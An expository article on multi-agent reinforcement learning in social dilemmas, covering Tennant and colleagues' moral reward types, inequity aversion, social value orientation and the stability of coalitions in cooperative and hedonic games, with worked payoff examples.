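# Coalitions among agents with different objectives, and the gap between reputation and cooperation

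## Social dilemmas, and four things to measure in a population

A multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents, such as trading programs, warehouse robots or assistants built on language models, whose actions affect one another's results. The agents may have different goals because different owners build them for different purposes. If agents can also choose their partners, some may deal mostly with one another, some may find few partners, and some may attract partners that exploit them.

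In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) simulated a population of agents with different moral objectives. They expected that "different coalitions" might arise among the types of agent, and that "popularity of agents may not directly correlate with cooperativeness". This raises the questions of which agents group together and whether the agents that others choose or praise are the ones that cooperate. Answering them requires a game in which cooperation is exactly defined, and separate measures of how much an agent earns, how often it cooperates, how often others choose it and how others rate it.

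### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The payoffs below (the agent's own comes first) are those of Tennant and colleagues. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the same numbers as its standard example.

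| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the agent more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 3 by cooperating.

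Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed makes an agent defect because exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it (4 rather than 3), and fear makes it defect because cooperating with a defector yields less than defecting against it (0 rather than 1). The prisoner's dilemma has both. Their definition of a social dilemma also requires steady cooperation to yield more than taking turns exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement, since two rounds of mutual cooperation give an agent 6, while exploiting once and being exploited once gives it 4.

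The same numbers have another reading, which matters for measurement. Let both players start with 1 point, and let cooperating cost an agent 1 point and bring its partner 3. All four cells of the table follow. Apart from the starting point, this is the donation game, with cost c = 1 and benefit b = 3. An agent's average payoff per game is therefore

1 − (its own cooperation rate) + 3 × (the rate at which its partners cooperated with it).

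So an agent's earnings depend three times as heavily on its partners' conduct as on its own, and its own cooperation lowers them.

Repetition changes the players' incentives, because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. But it matters whether the players know when the game will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people mostly ignore this reasoning except in the last few rounds. Without a known last round, the reasoning doesn't apply, and whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how much future rounds matter. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 expresses this as the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now or, equivalently, the chance that there will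 be a next round.

The strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. An agent that defects against it gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The loss outweighs the gain when γ exceeds 1/3. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the same threshold, c/b, for learning agents. They find a higher threshold, c/(b − c), which is 1/2 with these payoffs, for "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. In their simulations, agents learned win-stay, lose-shift more robustly because it recovers after an accidental defection and grim trigger does not.

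None of this means that cooperation should be expected. By a standard theorem, open-ended play has equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation, from none to all. How well a strategy does also depends on the strategies it plays against. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, won both of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran among submitted programs, but it came fourteenth of fifty in the most similar rerun, some twenty years later.

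### Learning from reward

Axelrod's entrants wrote their strategies by hand. A reinforcement-learning agent finds its own by trial and error: it acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Q-learning, the method of Tennant and colleagues, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the discounted total reward that each action will bring. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, write the update as

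new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next situation),

where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Leave the future out for a moment. If the estimate for defecting stands at 2 and a defection then earns 4, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 2.2. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with a small probability ε it acts at random, so that it keeps trying the alternatives. Its partners are learning as well, so the best action may change while the agent is still finding it.

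Geng and colleagues prove that, in games without repetition, mutual defection is the only true equilibrium of such learners. They also found that if ε is below 1 − √(c/b) (about 0.42 with the payoffs above), agents that begin with sufficiently optimistic estimates can settle into cooperating more than half the time, only because they try defection too rarely to estimate its value correctly. A high cooperation rate in a simulation is therefore not by itself evidence that cooperating benefits an agent more than defecting.

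Extrinsic reward is the payoff that the rules of the game give an agent, here 0, 1, 3 or 4. Intrinsic reward is an internally defined quantity that the agent learns to maximise, and it may differ from the payoff. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that much of machine learning uses intrinsic reward to encourage exploration, and that designers commonly add it to the extrinsic reward in a weighted sum. In work on social dilemmas, intrinsic reward more often represents a preference about other agents' results or about right conduct.

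In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) borrow two terms from social psychology. The "given matrix" contains the payoffs set by the game's rules, and the "effective matrix" contains the values a player places on the same outcomes. An altruist that counts only its partner's payoff puts 3 on mutual cooperation, 4 on cooperating with a defector, 0 on exploiting a cooperator and 1 on mutual defection. Cooperation is then its better choice whatever its partner does, so it faces no dilemma, though its partner may still face one. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), most studies of dilemmas that unfold over many steps have avoided such mismatches by giving all players the same intrinsic reward, or none.

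### Payoff, cooperation rate, popularity and reputation

Once objectives differ, four quantities that one might expect to move together can separate.

| Quantity | Definition | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | The extrinsic reward an agent collects, in total or per game | Both players' moves in every game |
| Cooperation rate | The share of an agent's games in which it cooperated | The agent's own moves |
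| Popularity | How often other agents choose it as a partner, as a share of all choices made | A log of who chose whom |
| Reputation | The assessment of the agent that others hold or can look up | Records or reports of its past acts, and a rule for judging them |

Payoff can be reported as a total or as an average per game, and the choice matters. In the simulations of Tennant and colleagues, each of 16 agents chooses one partner per episode and plays one game with it, so an agent plays once by its own choice and once more each time another agent chooses it. No payoff in the table is negative, so extra games can never lower the total, and an agent may have a high total merely because others keep choosing it. The average per game avoids this problem. Neither figure measures how well an agent did by its own objective, which requires its intrinsic reward.

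An agent's popularity should be compared with the share of choices it would receive if agents chose at random, which is 6.25% for each of 16 agents. Tennant and colleagues add up the choices by type of agent, so the baseline for a type with eight members is 50%. Popularity also doesn't show why agents choose a partner. A selfish agent gains 3 extra points from a cooperating partner whether it plans to cooperate in return or exploit that partner, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

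The log of choices also helps answer the first of the two questions, since it records which agents choose which partners. Here, a coalition is a set of agents who direct their cooperation to one another, by agreement or by learned habit. Two agents may choose each other repeatedly and defect every time, so finding coalitions requires combining the log of choices with the record of moves.

Reputation requires the most, because someone must observe the act, judge it and pass the judgement on. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) assumes the simplest arrangement, in which one observer watches each interaction and marks both players good or bad, and the whole population shares that view. In *SODE* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, the agent sees a public score for its opponent and a short history of play. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of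 Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) provides no score. Its agents see the earlier interactions of possible partners and learn for themselves how to interpret them. The agents of Tennant and colleagues see only each candidate's last move. One remembered move is hardly a reputation in the everyday sense, and a result about agents with so short a memory may not carry over to agents that can consult a long record.

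### Cooperation rate and cooperativeness

The cooperation rate describes what happened, while cooperativeness is an agent's disposition to cooperate, expressed as its probability of cooperating with each kind of partner. Leibo and colleagues call cooperativeness "a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions".

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.95 when it meets a cooperator and 0.05 when it meets a defector. If half its partners are cooperators, its cooperation rate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50. If nine in ten are, its rate rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, although the agent itself hasn't changed. A second agent that cooperates with probability 0.70 regardless of its partner would look more cooperative than the first when half the partners are cooperators, but less cooperative when nine in ten are.

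Some models assume away the difference between how often an agent cooperates and its disposition to cooperate. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) describes each agent by a single number, its probability of cooperating with any partner, so the two differ only by chance. This makes the mathematics tractable but leaves out agents that discriminate between partners, which are the ones likely to form coalitions.

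Measuring cooperativeness takes more data than measuring the rate. It requires a record of the agent's moves and the kind of partner it faced each time, with enough games against every kind. Partner selection makes this harder. If an agent plays 90 of its 100 games with cooperators, only ten remain for estimating its conduct towards defectors, which is often too few to distinguish a probability of 0.05 from one of 0.20. The cleaner method is to stop the learning and have every agent play against the same fixed set of partners.

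### Whether two measures agree

The second question asks whether popularity, or reputation, goes with cooperation. Raw figures are hard to compare, because a popularity of 0.10 and a cooperation rate of 0.95 are on different scales and nothing says that one should rise in a straight line with the other. A rank correlation avoids both problems. One ranks the agents on each measure and asks how far the two orders match. Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, is

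ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents, d is the difference between an agent's two ranks, and no two agents tie. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when knowing one says little about the other. Here is an invented population of five:

| Agent | Cooperation rate | Popularity | Rank by cooperation | Rank by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
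| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 22, which gives a ρ of −0.10, or almost no correlation. Without agent A, which is unpopular although it cooperates most, ρ among the other four is 0.80. Because a single unusual agent can change the result this much in a small population, the coefficient should always be reported with the list it was calculated from. With 16 agents, ρ has to reach roughly 0.5 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even that assumes 16 independent cases, which is doubtful when eight of the agents share an objective and all of them learn from one another. Repeated runs help, and Tennant and colleagues averaged over 20. They used charts to compare popularity with cooperation for each type of agent, and did not rely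 on a coefficient.

Popularity can be correlated with either the cooperation rate or cooperativeness. The cooperation rate is easier to use, but it depends partly on who chose the agent. The agent with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 will show a high rate if cooperators seek it out and a low one if defectors do, so some of the correlation would reflect the choosers. Cooperativeness avoids this problem because it is measured against the same partners for every agent. It is also the term Tennant and colleagues used.

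## Intrinsic objectives and the partners they favour

An agent's objective determines how it values the outcomes of a game, and so which partners are worth choosing. In Tennant and colleagues' population, nine types of agent play the same prisoner's dilemma for the same payoffs and differ only in the reward they learn from. The nine reward formulas are simple enough that a reader can work out which types gain from a cooperative partner, which from a defector, and which do equally well with both.

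### Nine rewards for one game

Selfish agents learn from the game's payoffs. Four prosocial types learn from rewards based on simplified ideas from moral philosophy. In utilitarianism, whether an act is right depends on its consequences for everyone, so the utilitarian agent's reward is the two players' total payoff. In deontological ethics, it depends on rules, and the rule here is not to defect against a partner that cooperated last time. Virtue ethics is based on traits of character, and Tennant and colleagues chose equality and kindness for the other two types. Each prosocial type has an antisocial opposite.

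In the table, r is the agent's own payoff and p is its partner's. The two deontological rewards depend on the partner's last move, so their entries are for the case where the partner repeats that move.

| Type | Reward for one game | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | r | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | r + p | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
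| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that last cooperated, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 − abs(r − p)/(r + p) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-utilitarian | −(r + p) | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a partner that last cooperated, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Inequality | abs(r − p)/(r + p) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
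| Aggression | 5 for defecting, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Cooperating raises the two players' total by 2 points whatever the partner does, so it is the dominant strategy for the utilitarian agent, as defecting is for the selfish agent. The equality agent does best by matching its partner's move, and it values mutual defection as much as mutual cooperation. The inequality agent does best by making the opposite move, so its best reply to a defector is to cooperate, even though Tennant and colleagues class it as antisocial.

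The bonus or penalty of 5 is close to the highest payoff in the game, which is 4. Smaller values didn't change the overall results.

Some developers have begun to train language models on objectives of this kind. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on the choices that follow from two utility functions, one self-interested and one morally motivated, in a prisoner's dilemma. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to shift models towards utilitarian or deontological reasoning, but virtue ethics proved harder to instil.

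### How the types play when they cannot choose

Before the population study, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested fixed pairs drawn from the selfish agent, the four prosocial types and a sixth agent whose reward mixed equality and kindness in equal parts. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, in 100 separate runs. Both agents saw the last moves of both players, and their exploration fell steadily from entirely random play to none. The payoffs differed slightly from those above, with 1 point for an exploited cooperator and 2 for each mutual defector. Cooperating therefore still lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 point, but raised its partner's by only 2.

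The selfish agent learned to defect against every type. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents learned to cooperate with every type, so in all runs they cooperated with one another and the selfish agent exploited them. The equality agent always ended in mutual defection with the selfish agent, and in half the runs with another equality agent, which fits a reward that values mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally. It also exploited the cooperative types in 15–20% of runs because it had not finished learning, as it slowly learned to cooperate in longer runs.

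Adding some concern for equality did not protect a kind agent from exploitation, because the mixed agent still scored higher by cooperating with a defector. It gets 0.7 by cooperating (half of an equality score of 0.4, plus half of a kindness score of 1) and only 0.5 by defecting. It became more defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

The selfish agent's behaviour depended on the game as well as on its objective. It never reached mutual cooperation with the utilitarian, deontological, kindness or mixed agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did in more than 55% of runs in the stag hunt, where an agent does best by cooperating with a cooperator.

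The final moves in these experiments were not enough to distinguish utilitarian, deontological and kind agents. Tennant and colleagues suggested that partner selection might separate the types. They expected utilitarian agents to do well by choosing cooperators, but found it harder to predict whether the equality agent's occasional exploitation would drive partners away.

### Who wants whom

Suppose an agent can choose between a partner it expects to cooperate and one it expects to defect. It will play once and make whichever move brings it the most reward. The best rewards below come from the formulas alone, not from an experiment.

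| Type | Best reward with an expected cooperator | Best reward with an expected defector | Its own move | Partner it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 1 | Defects | Cooperator |
| Malicious deontological | 5 | 0 | Defects against a cooperator, either move against a defector | Cooperator |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | Cooperates | Cooperator |
| Anti-utilitarian | −4 | −2 | Defects | Defector |
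| Kindness | 5 | 5 | Cooperates | Neither |
| Aggression | 5 | 5 | Defects | Neither |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | Matches the partner | Neither |
| Inequality | 1 | 1 | Does the opposite | Neither |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | Cooperates with a cooperator, either move against a defector | Neither |

The utilitarian, selfish, and malicious deontological agents all gain by choosing a cooperator, but only the utilitarian agent cooperates in return. The other two want cooperators so they can exploit them. The anti-utilitarian agent favours defectors because two defectors produce the smallest total payoff. The remaining five types, including three of the four prosocial types, have no reason to prefer a cooperator to a defector.

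Each of Tennant and colleagues' populations contains eight agents of one type and one of each other type. With a utilitarian majority, ten of the 16 agents favour cooperators, and eight of the ten will cooperate with them. With a selfish majority, ten agents also favour cooperators, but nine of them intend to defect. Cooperators could therefore be equally popular in both populations, but with a selfish majority their popularity would mostly lead to exploitation. With an anti-utilitarian majority, eight agents favour defectors and only three favour cooperators, so popularity might fall as cooperation rises.

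Few of these preferences are mutual. A selfish agent, for example, favours a utilitarian agent, which would prefer a different partner. Two utilitarian agents favour each other and cooperate when they meet, which is enough for a coalition. Two anti-utilitarian agents also favour each other, but they defect, so they do not form a coalition in the sense used here.

### What a one-round calculation leaves out

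The calculation assumes that an agent knows what its partner will do, whereas agents in the population study know only each candidate's last move. That move is enough for a malicious deontological agent, whose reward depends on it, but a selfish agent has to guess whether the partner will repeat it. Because of this uncertainty, the equality and inequality agents should also prefer predictable partners. If a partner cooperates with probability q, the highest reward the equality agent can expect is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is 1 if the partner always cooperates or always defects, but only 0.5 if it is equally likely to do either.

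Exploration can break a tie between cooperative and defecting partners. The agents choose their move at random in 5% of games, and half of those random moves are defections, so a deontological agent that has learned to cooperate still defects in 2.5% of its games. Each defection reduces its reward by 5 if the partner last cooperated and by nothing if the partner last defected. With a cooperative partner, the agent therefore loses an average of 0.125 per game, a small loss that no gain offsets. Early in training, when the agent's moves are close to random, the loss is about 2.5 per game. The agent can avoid this loss by choosing defectors, and in the population study deontological agents mostly did.

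The calculation also covers only one game, while these agents give future rewards almost full weight (γ = 0.99). A selfish agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 1 point. If its good record then attracts one extra partner that cooperates, it can defect against that partner and collect 4. Cooperating would therefore raise its total payoff if it increased the chance of such an extra game by more than about 25 percentage points. But the agents may find this hard to learn, because an agent sees its partner's last move but not its own when it plays, and the learning update averages the rewards from an episode's games instead of adding them up.

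Finally, the same objective can lead to different behaviour. In the simulations in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents that all had a learning rate of 0.2 ended up defecting unconditionally. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, a version of Tit for Tat that forgives some defections. You therefore can't always predict that a partner will defect just from knowing that it is selfish.

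### Inequity aversion

Most of the rewards of Tennant and colleagues replace the agent's payoff with something else. Another family keeps the payoff and subtracts a penalty for unequal results. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N agents, agent i's reward is

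U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over all the other agents j. The weight α penalises being behind others and β penalises being ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent gets 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection, −4α from being exploited and 4 − 4β from exploiting its partner. It always defects against a defector, and envy (α) strengthens that preference. It cooperates with a cooperator if its guilt (β) is above 1/4. With that much guilt, it matches its partner's move, as the equality agent does, but it also prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It therefore has reason both to look for cooperators and to treat them well. Among the nine types, only the utilitarian agent shares both reasons, but unlike this agent, it lets defectors exploit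 it.

Hughes and colleagues extended the formula to games in which rewards arrive at different moments. Their agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

e(t) = γλ × e(t − 1) + r(t),

where λ is a second fading factor. They tested groups of five in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, for which they get no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so agents that pick too many destroy the supply. In both games an agent can pay 1 point to fine another 50.

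Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two of the five agents consistently cleaned and the group's return was high. Envy didn't help there, but in Harvest a single envious agent could sustain the supply of apples by fining those that took too many, though the fines cancelled out much of the group's gain. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the penalty works by immediately punishing acts whose harm comes later.

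Hughes and colleagues call guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt sustained cooperation only when the whole group had it. The one-round result looks more reassuring because the agent there can defect against a defector. But in Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning to punish a free-rider also deprives everyone else of apples.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, expresses how much an agent cares about others as an angle φ. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use the angle to weigh outcomes:

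cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × average outcome of the others.

At 0° only the agent's own outcome counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the others' outcome counts. Mohamed and colleagues add a multiple of this sum to the agent's ordinary reward. With this sum as its only reward, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if 3 sin φ exceeds cos φ, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. It favours cooperators if 3 cos φ exceeds sin φ, because a partner's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 3 and lowers the partner's by 1.

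| Angle | Its own move | Partner it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to about 18° | Defects | Cooperator |
| About 18° to 72° | Cooperates | Cooperator |
| About 72° to 90° | Cooperates | Defector |

The utilitarian agent corresponds to 45°. Beyond 72°, the agent cares so much about its partner's payoff that it would rather cooperate with a defector, which gets 4, than with another cooperator, which gets 3. These extreme altruists favour the same partners as deontological agents, though for a different reason.

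McKee and colleagues, who studied groups with diverse orientations, use the angle as a target. They calculate the angle that the agent actually observes, θ = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward), and define

U = own reward − w × the absolute difference between the target angle and θ,

where w sets the strength of the preference. A 45° agent of this kind wants equal results, and mutual defection provides them. In the one-round game it always defects against a defector, and it cooperates with a cooperator only if w exceeds about 1.27 (with angles in radians). The 45° agent that weighs outcomes cooperates with both. Two studies can thus report the same orientation for agents that behave differently.

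Inequity aversion and both versions of social value orientation require an agent to know what others receive. This is easy in a simulation but harder among agents with different owners. Mohamed and colleagues let each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees others do, to estimate what it would have received in their place. In three games, including a version of Cleanup, agents using this method learned to cooperate where ordinary learners failed. In a harvesting game, however, agents with access to the true rewards produced more. The method also worked when two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest. Returns were more equal across agents than when agents could see the true rewards, and the group's total was similar.

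That is still a mild difference in objectives, since every agent wanted apples. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover agents whose rewards come from different events. If a kind agent used its own reward to judge an aggressive agent, it would conclude that the aggressive agent had gained nothing by defecting.

### Objectives that evolve

A designer chose each of these objectives in advance. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, instead used simulated evolution to find objectives for Cleanup and Harvest. An agent's total reward was its extrinsic reward plus an intrinsic reward

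u = vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b).

Here f lists the recent rewards of all five players in a game, with the agent's own first, and σ sets negative values to zero. The weights W, v and b define a small neural network, the reward network. Within a game, the agents learned from their total reward. Over many games, evolution copied the more successful weights and altered them slightly at random.

The results depended heavily on how success was defined. When each agent had its own reward network, and evolution selected that network for the agent's own extrinsic return, the networks tended to become selfish. With randomly chosen partners, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without intrinsic reward, whose return there was about zero. In Harvest, they did only moderately better.

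Wang and colleagues found two ways to obtain cooperation. The first was to group agents with others that had recently cooperated to a similar degree. This produced very high returns when the agents also had reward networks, but had no effect without them. The second was to give all five players the same reward network and select it for the group's total return, while still selecting each agent's policy for its individual return. This worked as well as grouping, even with random partners, and matched the results of the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

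Grouping agents by cooperation resembles partner selection, except that the researchers did the matching and had an honest record of each agent's behaviour. That record was still imperfect, because in Harvest the researchers rated agents as more cooperative the further their return fell below the group's average. An agent that was merely bad at picking apples would therefore have scored well. The shared network avoids this problem but needs someone who can select for the whole group's return. If separate owners each keep whichever version of their agent earns them the most, and the agents meet at random, the conditions are closer to those in which Wang and colleagues saw selfish objectives evolve.

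## When a coalition of agents with different aims is stable

Two utilitarian agents favour each other as partners, but this preference alone doesn't keep them together. One of them may do better with a third agent, and whether it can leave depends on who has to agree. Cooperative game theory studies which coalitions form and which last. Tennant and colleagues cited a work from this field, Shenoy's *On Coalition Formation* (1979), when they wrote that coalitions might arise among their types of agent.

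### The value of a coalition and the core

The value of a coalition is the total that its members can secure together, whether by trading with one another or by attacking outsiders. In the simplest models, members can pass points to one another (side payments), so they can divide this total however they like. A division is in the core if no group could get more by breaking away than the division already gives its members. If x_i is agent i's share and v(S) is the value of group S, the condition is

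Σ x_i over the members of S ≥ v(S), for every possible group S.

The agents can share only what they produce, and sometimes that is too little to keep them together. In one of Shenoy's examples, three agents get nothing alone, any two get 2 together, and all three get 2.5. Suppose agents 1 and 2 pair up and take 1 each. Agent 3, left with nothing, can offer agent 1 a split of 1.5 to 0.5, and both gain. Agent 2 now has nothing and can offer agent 3 an equal split, which gives both more than they have. A coalition of all three is unstable too, because any pair that gets less than 2 will leave. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts each agent twice, so the agents need at least 3 in total, but they have only 2.5. If the three could produce 3 or more, an equal split would be stable.

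Shenoy says that one outcome dominates another if it contains a coalition whose members all do better there than in the other outcome. The core is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. For games with an empty core, Shenoy proposes the "dynamic solution", a set of outcomes that agents keep moving between and never leave. Such a set always exists if the number of outcomes is finite. Agents that keep changing coalitions may therefore be doing what the theory predicts, and their training has not necessarily failed.

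When a rule fixes the shares, it can determine which coalitions last. In another of Shenoy's games, agent 1 has two votes, agents 2, 3 and 4 have one each, and a coalition with at least three votes wins a prize of 1. No coalition lasts if the winners divide the prize by the Shapley value, which pays each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could join. Agents 1 and 2 would get 1/2 each, but agent 1 does better with agents 3 and 4, because it then gets 2/3 and they get 1/6 each. Agents 3 and 4 prefer to join agent 2, since those three get 1/3 each, and agent 2 would rather return to agent 1 for 1/2.

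Now suppose the winners divide the prize in proportion to their power in the full group of four, which is 1/2 for agent 1 and 1/6 for each of the others. Agent 1 would take 3/4 of the prize in a coalition with agent 2, leaving agent 2 with 1/4. The three weaker agents would each get 1/3 in a coalition without agent 1, so they stay together.

### When rewards cannot change hands

Once a rule fixes each agent's share, the agents have nothing to bargain over and can only rank the coalitions they might join. A hedonic game starts from these rankings. *Altruism in coalition formation games* (Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe, 2023) defines hedonic games so that an agent is indifferent between two partitions of the population if its own coalition is the same in both. Hedonic games suit agents with intrinsic rewards because agents can't transfer those rewards. For example, a kind agent can't persuade its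 partner to stay by giving away part of the reward it gets from cooperating.

Since agents can't pay each other to stay, the stability of a partition depends on which moves the rules allow. Three definitions are common.

| Notion | A partition is stable if | Who may block a move |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | No agent would rather join another existing coalition or be alone | Nobody |
| Individual stability | No agent would rather make such a move to a coalition that accepts it | Any member of the coalition it wants to join, if the newcomer would make that member worse off |
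| Core stability | No group of agents would all rather form a coalition of their own | Any member of the new group that would not gain |

Suppose an exploiter wants to join two cooperators that would be worse off if it did. If no other agent wants to move, the partition is individually stable because the cooperators can refuse, but it isn't Nash stable. None of the three definitions lets the remaining members of a coalition stop an agent from leaving.

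### A cycle among three agents

Suppose agent A would rather pair with B than with C, B would rather pair with C than with A, and C would rather pair with A than with B. Each would rather be in either pair than be alone or in a group of all three. These preferences could arise if A needs something from B, B needs something from C, and C needs something from A.

| Current partition | Pair that breaks it | Why both agents gain |
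|---|---|---|
| AB, with C alone | BC | B prefers C to A, and C was alone |
| BC, with A alone | AC | C prefers A to B, and A was alone |
| AC, with B alone | AB | A prefers B to C, and B was alone |

Each of the three possible pairings leads to another, in a cycle. Whether all three agents are together or all are alone, any two would rather form a pair. So no partition is core stable. In Shenoy's terms, the three pairings form a dynamic solution.

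The pairings are also neither Nash stable nor individually stable, because in each one an agent would leave its partner for another agent that welcomes it. An agent that leaves the group of three on its own ends up alone. If the agents like being alone even less than being all together, none of them will leave on its own, and the group is both Nash and individually stable. If they would rather be alone, no partition is stable under any of the three definitions.

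This cycle can't arise if both members of each pair value it equally. AB would then have to be worth more than AC by A's ranking, AC more than BC by C's, and BC more than AB by B's, which is impossible. Utilitarian agents value a pair equally because each counts the two players' total payoff, but selfish agents may not, since what A gets from B can differ from what B gets from A.

### What concern for others changes

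One might expect agents that care about each other to form more stable coalitions. Altruistic hedonic games, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, make it possible to check. Each agent regards every other agent as a friend or an enemy, and friendship is mutual. In a population of n agents, agent i values coalition C at

v_i(C) = n × (number of its friends in C) − (number of its enemies in C).

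One friend therefore outweighs any number of enemies. *Popularity and Strict Popularity in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (Kerkmann and Rothe, 2022) defines three degrees of altruism, which combine this valuation with those of the agent's friends in the same coalition. Here F is the friends' average valuation and M is a very large number.

| Degree | What the agent maximises | In words |
|---|---|---|
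| Selfish first | M × v_i + F | Its own valuation, with its friends' average as a tie-breaker |
| Equal treatment | The average of v_i and its friends' valuations | Itself and each friend equally |
| Altruistic treatment | v_i + M × F | Its friends' average, with its own valuation as a tie-breaker |

Suppose agent B is friends with agents A and C, but A and C are enemies. A and B are in a coalition, and C wants to join.

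| Agent | Valuation with C outside | Valuation with C inside |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

If the agents put themselves first, A refuses C because A's valuation would fall from 3 to 2. Under equal treatment, both members accept C. A's average of its own valuation and B's would rise from 3 to 4, and B's average over itself and its friends would rise from 3 to about 3.3. Under altruistic treatment, A still accepts because it considers B's valuation, which would double. But B refuses because its only friend in the coalition has a valuation of 3, and if C joined, its two friends would have 2 each. So under individual stability, C joins only under equal treatment, the middle degree of altruism.

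B's refusal is odd, because C is also its friend and would gain by joining. B ignores that gain because it counts C's valuation only once C is in B's coalition. Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe object to this feature of altruistic hedonic games. They construct a population of ten in which an agent and all its friends value one partition more highly than another, yet the agent prefers the other under both equal and altruistic treatment. In their own model, agents care about their friends in every coalition, not only their own, so the game is strictly no longer hedonic. If B adds up its friends' valuations in this way, C's arrival raises the sum from 3 to 4, and B accepts.

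How an agent combines the valuations also matters. If an agent under equal treatment goes by the lowest valuation among itself and its friends, A refuses C again, because admitting C lowers it from 3 to 2. Knowing that agents "care about others" is therefore not enough to predict whether they will admit a newcomer.

### Popular partitions

In research on hedonic games, "popular" describes a partition of the agents into coalitions, not an agent that others often choose as a partner. A partition is popular if no other partition beats it in a majority vote among the agents who prefer one of the two.

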